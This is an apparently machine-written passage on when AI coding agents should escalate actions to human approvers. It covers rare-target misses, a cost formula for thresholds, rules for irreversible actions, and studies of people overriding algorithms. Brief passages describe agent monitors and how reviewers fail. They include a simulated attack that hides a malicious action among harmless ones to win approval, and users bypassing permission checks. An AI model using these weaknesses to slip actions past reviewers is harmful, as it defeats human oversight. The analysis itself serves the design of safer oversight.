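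Over nine months, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. The extra cases raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing them. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening.

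The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than the frequency of cancer, so rarity may not explain the whole gap in misses. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have led to fewer misses in the clinic, since the radiologists believed those cases were real patients. Misses were higher in the clinic, but false alarms were lower (20%, compared with 27% in the laboratory), though the difference in false alarms could be chance. This pattern suggests the radiologists needed stronger evidence in the clinic before they called a case suspicious.

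When harmful actions are rare, raising the threshold for escalation makes sense if the goal is to make as few mistakes as possible, as Meehl and Rosen's arithmetic shows. But it is a bad policy when missing a harmful action is much worse than a false alarm. A human approver may gradually raise the threshold without deciding to, whereas a formula's threshold stays where someone set it.

Extremely rare targets are even harder to spot. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The underlying study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection rates closely tracked how often each item appeared. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, harmful prompts make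 up only 0.1% of the total, and any one kind, such as a leaked password, is rarer still. Approvers aren't searching images, however, so the 27% is not a forecast of how many harmful prompts they would catch.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, and what might help depends on the reason. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people often knew a target was there but had already pressed the wrong button. When they could correct their last response, they caught many of these mistakes. If approvers make the same kind of error, giving them a few seconds to cancel an approved command would be a simple safeguard.

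But an undo button doesn't help people who never noticed the target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which people missed 32% of rare targets under ordinary conditions. In more than half of those misses, they had never looked directly at the target. For *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and regularly asked them whether their minds had been on the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. This evidence depends on people reporting their own lapses, but it would fit the decline among Anthropic's testers as they answered more prompts.

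Rarity can make people more willing to raise an alarm. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) discusses an earlier experiment in which people doing a simple categorization task became more willing to call something a target as targets became rarer. The paper's title gives feedback as part of the explanation. Approvers get almost no feedback, but this may not make them more suspicious, because Dewis and colleagues' participants got no feedback on their searches either and still missed more of the rare targets.

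### Planted test items

If people miss harmful actions because they seldom see one, an obvious remedy is to show them more. Researchers have tried other remedies, such as making people wait before answering, showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, and splitting the image into two halves, but none of these removed the effect of rarity. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007. The only one that increased the detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but this also raised false alarms.

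The experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* scattered test items through the work. In the last experiment, this raised the detection of real targets from 68.7% to 74.4%, while false alarms stayed below 2%. Much of the benefit appeared even without feedback on the test items, which suggests that the improvement came from making targets seem more common.

Planted items helped people find targets of the same kind, but in another experiment they didn't help people find a kind that was never planted. The planting rate was also high, at 50 planted items for every 150 real ones. At that rate, an approver who sees 100 real prompts a day would also get about 33 fake ones, which would add to the fatigue that escalation is supposed to relieve.

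Airports already plant test items on a large scale. Their X-ray machines insert a stored picture of a gun or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and afterwards display a message saying it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require these tests, partly to keep screeners alert and partly to identify those who miss too much. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

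In one study, airport screeners caught 88% of planted threats. Their detection rate for real threats may differ, because some of the planted ones are easy to recognize as fake. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

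It is unclear how much the planted images improve detection of real threats. One comparison found higher detection rates at airports that had adopted the system than at those that hadn't, but performance data from the system are classified. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better at catching cancers than having two people screen each mammogram.

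Planted prompts for approvers would need to resemble what the agent might propose at that moment and cover many kinds of harm. If a command to erase the whole disk appeared while the agent was correcting a spelling mistake, it would mainly train people to spot tests. The program would also have to prevent planted commands from running, even if the approver said yes. With those precautions, a few planted prompts could give approvers some of the feedback their work lacks, but the laboratory results give little reason to expect them to make approvers much better at catching other kinds of harmful actions.

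## How should the cost of a missed action set the threshold?

The threshold for escalating an action should depend on how the loss a review is likely to prevent compares with what the review costs.

Suppose an action has a probability *p* of being harmful, and the harm would cost *L*. If the reviewer stops a share *s* of the harmful actions they see, escalating this one prevents an expected loss of *psL*. The review costs *c*, mostly in the reviewer's time. The action may also be harmless, with probability 1 − *p*, and the reviewer wrongly stops a share *f* of harmless actions, each at a cost *V* in delay or lost work. Escalation is worthwhile when

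*psL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fV*

If the reviewer never stops a harmless action, the last term disappears and the condition becomes

*p* > *c* / (*sL*)

Suppose a review costs $1, or 36 seconds of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour, and a harmful action costs $10,000. If the reviewer stops 90% of harmful actions, escalating is worth the cost when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 9,000. If the reviewer stops 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,400. False stops also raise the threshold. If the first reviewer also stops 5% of harmless actions, at $20 each, every escalation costs about $1 more and the threshold doubles to about 1 in 4,500.

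Escalation is worth less when the reviewer is weak, however costly a miss would be. An action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10,000 in harm has an expected loss of $10. A $1 review prevents $9 of that loss if the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, but only $1.36 if the reviewer catches 13.6%. If the harm would cost $1 million, the weak reviewer's threshold falls to 1 in 136,000, so nearly every action should be reviewed, but the reviewer would still miss 86.4% of the harm.

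The program could also block an action, which prevents all of the harm but costs $20 whenever the action was harmless. With the original $10,000 loss and a reviewer who never stops a harmless action, the 90% reviewer is the cheapest option for risks between 1 in 9,000 and about 1 in 54. At higher risks, blocking is cheaper. For the 13.6% reviewer, the range is only 1 in 1,400 to about 1 in 460.

### Unequal costs in other fields

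Banks face a similar choice with card payments. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, the bank loses $20 if it refuses a legitimate payment, because this annoys the customer, and gains $20 if it refuses a fraudulent one. It loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment, and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

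Agent actions also differ in how much harm they can do, so a single risk threshold for all of them would be a mistake. Deleting a log file and deleting a customer database need different values of *L*. Elkan adds that the costs can be measured in money, wasted time or the severity of an illness, as long as they all start from the same baseline, which in the formula above is letting the action run.

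Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give a general rule for how strong the evidence must be before a yes is justified. For escalation, it amounts to

*S* = (harmless actions / harmful actions) × (cost of escalating a harmless action / gain from escalating a harmful one)

where *S* is how many times more typical of harmful actions than of harmless ones the evidence has to be. With the 90% reviewer, escalating a harmless action costs $1 and escalating a harmful one gains $8,999 on average. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, *S* is about 0.11, so even an action that looks fairly ordinary should go to review. If one in 100,000 is harmful, *S* is about 11, and only suspicious-looking actions should.

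In practice, people often leave thresholds where they were first set. Manufacturers chose the cut-offs for early HIV tests when laboratories used the tests to screen donated blood, and didn't change them when doctors began using the tests for diagnosis. Infection rates in the groups tested ranged from about 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. According to Swets and colleagues, that range alone should have moved *S* from about 3,000 to nearly 1.

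When nobody sets a threshold, each person uses their own. In the 1970s, the US Air Force had 121 technicians use ultrasound to check the same 149 pieces of metal for cracks. Some raised almost no false alarms, while others flagged nearly every uncracked piece.

Language models vary in a similar way. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) told models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then asked whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini began to prefer acting at about 53% accuracy and GPT-5-nano at 91%. If the person is always right, those thresholds suit errors that cost about 2 times and 11 times as much as an escalation. Telling a small Qwen model that an error cost four times as much as an escalation raised its share of right choices only from 62% to 64%. Also letting it reason first raised this to 79%. Newer models may do better, but a company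 that hasn't tested the model it uses for triage doesn't know what threshold it has adopted.

The formula also needs accurate estimates of *p*, often for very small risks. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a program that predicts whether a river will be dangerously warm for salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert review at 1. If the expert is always right, a day the program calls safe should go to review when the chance of error is above 1%, while a day it calls dangerous should go to review only when that chance is above 33%.

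They then built a richer risk score, which ranked the program's errors slightly better than the program's own confidence did. But using the score cost more, 0.567 a day against 0.416, because it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. The score had to be accurate for risks near 1%, and they had only 1,195 cases to fit it. Checking estimates near a threshold of 1 in 9,000 takes a far larger log, because among 10,000 actions that each carry that risk, only about one will turn out to be harmful.

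### When reviewers can handle only so many cases

The formula assumes that another review is always available for $1. If reviewers have time for only a fixed number of cases, the best policy is to rank actions by the expected loss that a review would prevent and start at the top. The figures in this table are invented and assume the 90% reviewer.

| Proposed action | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Expected loss prevented |
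|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a table in the production database | 1 in 2,000 | $500,000 | $225.00 |
| Force-push to a shared branch | 1 in 50 | $2,000 | $36.00 |
| Email a draft to a mailing list nobody mentioned | 1 in 10 | $100 | $9.00 |
| Delete an old log file nobody mentioned | 1 in 5 | $10 | $1.80 |
| Reformat 40 files, as the user asked | 1 in 1,000 | $200 | $0.18 |

If review capacity were unlimited, the first four actions would each be worth a $1 review. If the reviewer has time for only two, they should see the database change and the force-push, which prevents $261 of expected loss. Ranking by the chance of harm alone would send them the log file and the email instead and prevent $10.80. Yu and colleagues prove that when actions are ranked by expected loss, each extra review saves no more than the one before it, so a reviewer prevents the most loss in the first few hours of the day.

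When the queue is full, each review also takes time that another case could have used. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people checking AI drafts. In the model, congestion means that reviewers should let more drafts through unchecked and spend less time on each draft they do check. Shorter checks would probably lower *s*.

Fatigue could lower *s* as well. If fatigue caused the whole decline among Anthropic's testers, from about 17% to about 5%, the threshold for a $10,000 loss would rise during a session from 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 500.

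An escalation can look worthwhile by itself and still increase total losses. Suppose a reviewer sees 20 actions a day with a total expected loss of $2,000 and prevents 80% of it, or $1,600. Someone then adds 80 minor actions with an expected loss of $2 each. At an 80% catch rate, each added review would prevent $1.60 in expected loss and cost $1. But if the extra work lowers the catch rate to 70% for all actions, the total loss prevented falls to $1,512, and the added reviews cost $80.

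In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated reviewer fatigue with 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer was perfect for the first 25 reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. Escalating everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through. The best policy escalated 64% of all actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. The best escalation rate depends heavily on how quickly real reviewers tire, which Turan assumed rather than measured.

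An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the policy escalated 88% of routine actions, hiding the malicious action among 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time. When the policy escalated 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

Swets and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down their collision-warning devices because the alarms were distracting pilots and controllers. Buyers of cockpit alarms commonly specified how many dangers a system must catch, but not how many false alarms it could raise. One remedy for agent review is to limit how many cases each reviewer gets in a given period, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends.

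### Absolute rules for actions nobody can undo

Some losses are difficult to price. No payment makes a leaked medical record secret again, and a company may not know what its only copy of some research data is worth. *Metis AI* (2026) argues that ordinary expected-value calculations are biased towards irreversible actions. It draws on the economists Dixit and Pindyck, who treat an irreversible commitment as giving up a valuable option to wait and learn more. It also cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that irreversible catastrophes deserve more than their proportionate weight.

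*L* should include the value of being able to wait. If an agent deletes a database today, nobody can choose to keep it after learning tomorrow that somebody needs it. Jonas's view is harder to include because it rejects weighing a catastrophe by its probability. A very large *L* partly reflects his view, but it lowers the threshold towards zero and sends nearly every action to review. One of Turan's tests penalized wrongly allowing one of the worst actions 50 times as heavily as escalating a safe one. The policy with the lowest total penalty escalated almost everything, and avoiding every miss meant a false-alarm rate of about 100%.

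An absolute rule applies to a kind of action regardless of its estimated risk, which is an advantage when the stakes are high. For a $1 million loss and the 90% reviewer, the threshold would be 1 in 900,000, and hardly anyone could check whether a score was accurate at that level. An absolute rule also leaves less room for a persuasive excuse. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, bans sending private data outside, and a user who wants to do so must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add their own prohibitions. An absolute rule can still fail if the model doesn't recognize that an action belongs to a prohibited category.

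A rule that always asks a person is weaker than a prohibition because it still depends on *s*, the reviewer's chance of stopping a harmful action. With the reviewer whose rate was 13.6%, the rule would stop about one harmful action in seven.

Both kinds of rule can produce many false alarms. In Anthropic's sample, about 800 of every 100,000 calls looked irreversible. Reviewing them at 33 seconds each would take more than seven hours, mostly spent on emails and other actions that users wanted. Even a threat to human life doesn't justify an unlimited number of false alarms. Swets and colleagues describe a proposed luggage scanner that would catch 95% of plastic explosives and flag 5% of harmless bags. Bombs are so rare that the scanner would have raised an estimated 5 million false alarms for each true one.

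Irreversibility alone is too broad a test, because a thank-you note is as impossible to unsend as a leaked password. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions into five classes by how well someone could recover from them, and by default requires approval for the three hardest to recover from. It warns that an action can do serious harm even if someone can later make up for it, so the classes don't replace judgments about severity and authorization. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists moving money and making regulatory filings as irreversible, and contacting a customer as hard to reverse. It seems sensible to keep absolute rules for a short list of actions that are both severe and irreversible, and to use the formula for everything else.

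Engineers can shorten that list by making more actions reversible. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy of a file or database entry before an agent overwrites or deletes it. If restoring the copy costs $50 and nothing else goes wrong, *L* drops from $10,000 to $50 and the 90% reviewer's threshold rises from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 45. The system can't recall a message or a payment, and *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the local machine.

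### Harmless steps that add up

Judging each action separately can miss the combined loss from a series of them. Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases of $10, all based on one reading of the user's request, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reading is wrong. If *L* is only the $10, having the 90% reviewer check a purchase prevents less than a cent of expected loss, so no purchase goes to review. But if checking the first purchase would reveal the misunderstanding, that $1 review prevents $1.80 of expected loss. *L* for the first purchase should therefore include the losses from all the later purchases that depend on it.

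*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about errors that spread. If mistakes in unreviewed actions feed into later unreviewed actions, the expected harm from each unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that go unreviewed. Removing the last few reviews therefore adds more expected harm than removing the first few.

A check partway through a task may save time even when no serious harm is at stake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that balances the time users spend confirming an agent's work against the time they would spend finding an error and redoing the steps after it. In a test with 48 people, checks placed using the model cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end. Because the model minimizes time, a task with irreversible steps would need earlier checks than the model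 gives.

The hardest cases are violations in which each step is permitted but the combination is forbidden, such as sending the auditor the file of raw invoices in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Their automated monitor caught 69 of 80 such violations, but only 16 without its memory of earlier steps. When they used the full monitor to block actions, one agent's unsafe effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs under attack, and its completed tasks fell from 104 to 100 in 120 ordinary runs.

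Those results depend on a nearly complete record. With parts of it missing, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 violations, and blocking every action it couldn't assess reduced completion of ordinary tasks to 77%. A simpler defence is to limit a running total, such as the money an agent spends in a day or the number of records it exports. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

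### What people have to settle first

Most of the formula is factual. An organization can try to measure how often actions are harmful, how many of the harmful ones its reviewers stop, how many harmless ones they block, and how long a review takes. *L* and *V* are partly factual too. For example, someone can estimate the hours needed to restore a database. But data can't determine how bad it is for an assistant to read private messages, or whether an out-of-scope action that hurts nobody counts as a loss at all. People also have to decide which actions to prohibit unconditionally.

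The people setting the threshold don't need a dollar figure for each cost, because only the ratio of costs matters. They can instead decide how many unnecessary reviews they would accept to stop one action of a certain kind. If that number is *N* and false stops are negligible, the threshold is 1/(*sN*).

Setting an escalation threshold puts a value on a missed action, even if the team never states one. As Swets and colleagues put it, "any threshold implies some cost-benefit structure". If a team escalates only actions with at least a 1% chance of harm, each review costs $1, and the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, the team is in effect valuing a miss at about $111. NEXUS uses a threshold of 0.70 for plans that trigger none of its fixed rules. With the same reviewer and no false stops, that threshold makes sense only if a miss costs no more than about 1.6 times as much as a review.

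Reasonable people will set the threshold differently, and more data wouldn't settle their disagreement. In one survey of directors of AIDS testing centres, 43% would advise a patient against pregnancy if the chance of infection was above 15%, while another 30% would wait until it reached 95%. Swets and colleagues add that no court has said how many safe people should be hospitalized to prevent the release of one violent patient. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe.

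Who sets the threshold also matters, because the person who does the reviews may not be the one harmed by a missed action. A programmer may spend all day approving prompts, while a missed action could delete colleagues' branches. If the programmer alone sets the threshold, they have a reason to set it too high. An organization could let users choose their own thresholds for files that only they use, and set a maximum for shared systems.

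## Do people improve a formula when they may overrule it?

A threshold determines what a formula recommends, but most schemes let a person override the recommendation. People who do so usually believe they know something about the case that the formula leaves out, and sometimes they do. But in two large field studies, one of bail judges and one of hiring managers, people who overrode the formula mostly made the results worse.

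### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best argument for overrides in his 1954 book. Suppose an equation uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then mentions that he has just broken a leg, nobody sensible would stick with the equation. It has no term for broken legs and probably never will, because they are too rare in any set of past cases.

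A fracture is an unusually good reason to override a formula, because anyone can confirm it with an X-ray and it will almost certainly change the evening's plans. An approver may have reasons just as good. For example, a formula might classify deleting a six-month-old branch as routine, while the approver knows that a colleague is showing that code to a customer this afternoon. The approver may also know that an alarming command is exactly what they asked for.

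Meehl also warned that people see broken legs far too often. Suppose the equation is right on 90% of ordinary evenings. Over several years, an observer correctly spots eight broken legs, fixing eight errors, but also overrides the equation on 40 ordinary evenings for reasons that turn out to be irrelevant. The equation would have been right on 36 of those evenings and wrong on four, so these overrides add 36 errors and fix four. The observer finishes with 24 more errors than the equation alone would have made. On these figures, overriding does net harm once there are more than ten imagined broken legs for every eight real ones.

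### Bail judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured how often judges have good reasons for overriding an algorithm. Judges in a large US city received a points-based score predicting whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, along with a recommendation to release or detain. They could override the recommendation for any reason. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the 62 judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

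Some judges may override only because they are more lenient than the people who designed the score. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 80% with the lowest scores. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it by comparing judges, who received their cases more or less at random.

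At the same release rates, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have had better results by choosing their overrides with a coin flip.

The better judges overrode the score no less often than the others, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, although far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. The better judges seem to have done better because of how they used facts that the score left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state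 address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors noted in the defendant's report, which predict a lot.

To check this, Angelova and colleagues adapted a test that researchers had once run on clinical psychologists. They built a formula that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts the algorithm also had. The better judges outperformed this formula, so their departures from it reflected useful information. The weaker judges did worse than the formula, as nearly all of the psychologists had done against formulas that predicted their own decisions.

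Vivid events also distracted the weaker judges. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points at its lowest, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study. Such a case is almost no evidence about the next defendant, and the better judges showed no such pattern. An approver who has just heard about a colleague's wiped database may react the same way as the weaker judges.

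The bail judges had little opportunity to find decisive facts that the formula omitted. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes. An approver who wrote the agent's instructions starts with more private knowledge than the judges had. The judges also had a single legal aim, to limit misconduct among the people they released, whereas approvers may not accept a formula's definition of harm.

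An organization that wanted to reserve overrides for the skilled 10% would have trouble finding them. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to say reliably how any one judge performed. Harmful tool calls are also likely to be much rarer than missed court dates and new arrests, so it would take far longer to tell whether an approver is skilled.

### Hiring managers

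The second study, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), used recruitment records from 15 firms that hire for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers received the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

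The firms all paid to train their recruits and wanted them to stay, but half of those who left did so within 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay, but by less where managers made more exceptions. The estimated gain was roughly 26% at a site with an average exception rate and about 9% at a site one standard deviation above it. Hoffman and colleagues also compared managers at the same site and found that an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays 6% to 7% shorter.

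These managers weren't part of an experiment, and the researchers had no record of job offers, so a yellow hire counts as an exception even if every green applicant had turned the job down. To get around this, the researchers looked at higher-rated applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too uncertain to mean much. In the firms that measured output, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster.

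The managers who overrode the formula more often had worse results, but good and bad judges overrode it equally often. A high override rate is therefore a good reason to review someone's overrides, but it doesn't prove that those overrides are bad.

### Call workers who caught a faulty score

Overrides worked better at a child welfare hotline. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation. Since 2016, a statistical model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a software fault that had entered some of the model's inputs as zero. Workers sometimes saw a wrong score because of the fault, and the researchers could later calculate the correct one.

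Workers often acted as if they knew the right score. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The investigations suggest they were right. The county opened a case for the family after more than half of the investigations where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. The workers weren't simply ignoring the tool, because the share of the highest-risk calls they sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71% after they began using it.

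De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the caller's account and look up the original records, which had the correct values for inputs that the fault had set to zero. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed, and new staff who had always had a score might not do as well. An approver who sees only one line of command text has no comparable way to discover that a formula has wrongly recorded a public server as private.

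The workers were less successful when the score was too high. Except at the very top of the scale, they treated those calls much like correctly scored ones. In a follow-up, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found a slight tendency to follow the strongest warning when the tool displayed it by mistake, though that estimate is statistically weak. They also found that racial and socioeconomic gaps were substantially smaller in the workers' decisions than they would have been under the score alone, so overrides can serve aims that a formula leaves out.

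The fault didn't occur at random, so the affected calls may have differed from the rest in ways that made them easier to recognize. The hotline study is also narrower than the bail study. It shows that workers' overrides tended to be in the right direction when the score was broken, but not that workers would have beaten a score that was working properly. People may be useful for catching a malfunctioning formula even where their overrides of a sound one do harm.

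### Why people override

People may depart from a formula because they have, or think they have, better information, but they may also do so because they have lost trust in it. In 2015 the behavioural researcher Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues explain that some people then prefer human judgment even when they have clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. In a 2018 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues described a partial remedy. People were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

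Users notice a checker's false alarms at once but may never find out about its misses. Distrust based on visible errors will therefore lead users to choose fewer checks, even if the misses do more damage. The 2018 result suggests giving users limited control, such as a choice between two thresholds, so that they don't abandon the formula altogether.

Blame also affects whether people overrule a recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already had algorithmic risk predictions before the state added explicit recommendations. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%, even though it gave judges no new information about risk. Albright's explanation is that judges take less of the blame for a rearrest if they followed the recommendation and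 more if they departed from it.

Blame can also explain which way people override. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers could recommend departing from the algorithm if a supervisor approved. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. If a released defendant commits a crime, the mistake is obvious, but hardly anyone notices when a detained defendant would have caused no trouble if released.

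An approver probably has more incentive to allow an action than to refuse it. Refusing delays the approver immediately, while any harm from allowing the action may come later and fall on others. If a checker has already recommended allowing it, the approver also has an excuse for doing so. Approvers with a free choice are therefore likely to use it mostly to allow actions.

### Overriding in advance

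The judges, managers and call workers overrode one case at a time, but users of coding agents often override a whole set of checks before the agent has proposed anything. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a shell allow rule by June 2026, and almost all of them had a very broad one. Of all active users, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule that permits nearly as much, such as one for every command beginning with "python". The share with a handwritten rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

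Other users had gone further. About 62% had either switched to the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

A user can't justify a standing rule like these by pointing to a broken leg in a particular case, because they write the rule before seeing the cases it will cover. They may have a good general reason for it, though. If the agent works on a disposable machine that holds nothing of value and can't reach anything else, few actions can do much harm, and reviewing them would waste time. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the sessions without checks ran on such machines. A rule that made sense there becomes dangerous if the user later copies the settings to a computer that can reach the company's database.

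Convenience is probably a more common motive. The software company Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Bad triage partly causes bulk overrides, since people who have to approve hundreds of harmless commands will look for a way to stop the prompts.

### Adding review and waiving it

An override can add a review that the formula didn't require, as when the approver stops a routine-looking deletion because of the customer demonstration. It can also waive reviews that the formula did require, as when the user allows every Python command, which skips thousands.

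Wrongly waiving a review costs far more than adding an unnecessary one. In the earlier example, a review costs $1, a harmful action costs $10,000, and the reviewer stops 90% of harmful actions. Adding reviews therefore breaks even if just one in 9,000 of the added actions is harmful, so a person can be wrong about nearly all of them without a net loss. But waiving reviews loses money if more than one in 9,000 of the waived actions is harmful.

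This also means that if the formula puts the chance of harm at 1 in 100, a good enough reason for waiving must lower that chance at least ninetyfold. "I asked for exactly this command, on this server" might do that, but "it looks fine to me" can't. For an old log file worth $10, waiving is worthwhile as long as no more than about one in nine of the waived actions is harmful, so users can reasonably decide for themselves.

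There is a little evidence that people are also better at adding cases than at waiving them. The hotline workers were good at spotting scores that were too low and less good at spotting scores that were too high. The hiring managers' exceptions were a kind of waiver, since each meant accepting someone the test had rated below another applicant, and the results were poor. But the bail judges also made poor overrides in the cautious direction. Slightly more than half of their overrides went against a recommendation to release, and the weaker judges detained low-risk people after hearing about an unrelated crime. The main reason to treat the two kinds of override differently is that their consequences differ.

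Allegheny County already treats the two kinds of override differently. A call worker can send a low-scoring call for investigation without asking anyone, but needs a supervisor's approval to drop a call flagged because the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is near the top of the scale. Even so, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, workers investigated only 66% of flagged calls, and 57% of those flagged because of the software fault. The approval rule allowed justified exceptions, but the study doesn't show how many of the other exceptions were mistakes.

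There should also be a limit on adding reviews, since an anxious approver could fill the reviewers' queue for a week after one bad incident. A daily allowance would probably be enough, because it would make people choose the cases that worry them most.

Banning waivers would be a mistake, partly because people find ways around rules they can't openly override. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people working in or around US pretrial services. In Virginia, officers who want to depart from a risk tool's recommendation must give the court a written reason. Many of those Riley interviewed admitted that they also influenced the result informally, for instance in how they entered the facts the tool uses. One officer argued that 20 hours of work a week should count as employment whether or not the person paid tax on it. Such informal overrides may leave no record, so nobody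 can check whether they were right. A programmer who can't waive a review could do much the same by describing a live database as a test copy in the agent's standing instructions.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will also require that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop the system. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of a product.

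A sensible scheme would let anyone add reviews up to a set limit and let users waive reviews freely when little is at stake. When more is at stake, a waiver should cover one action or one short task, include a brief reason, and expire afterwards. A waiver that affects shared systems should also need the agreement of someone who would bear part of any loss. Writing down the reason takes a few seconds and makes users say whether they know of a decisive fact that the formula leaves out or are just tired of being asked.

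## Do combined schemes beat people or formulas alone?

Combining a person with an algorithm usually produces better decisions than the person would make alone. The combination less often beats whichever of the two is better alone, and an organization could simply use that one instead. The result depends a lot on whether the person or the algorithm acts last, and on what information it has by then.

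The bail judges and hiring managers used one kind of combined scheme, in which a person receives a score as advice and then decides. There are at least five other kinds.

| Combination | Who acts last | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A score advises a person | The person, on every action | Each permission prompt shows a risk score |
| A formula selects and a person rules | The person, on escalated actions only | A rule brings up a prompt for every "git push" |
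| A person's rating goes into a formula | The formula | The user rates how clearly they authorized the action, and a points total decides |
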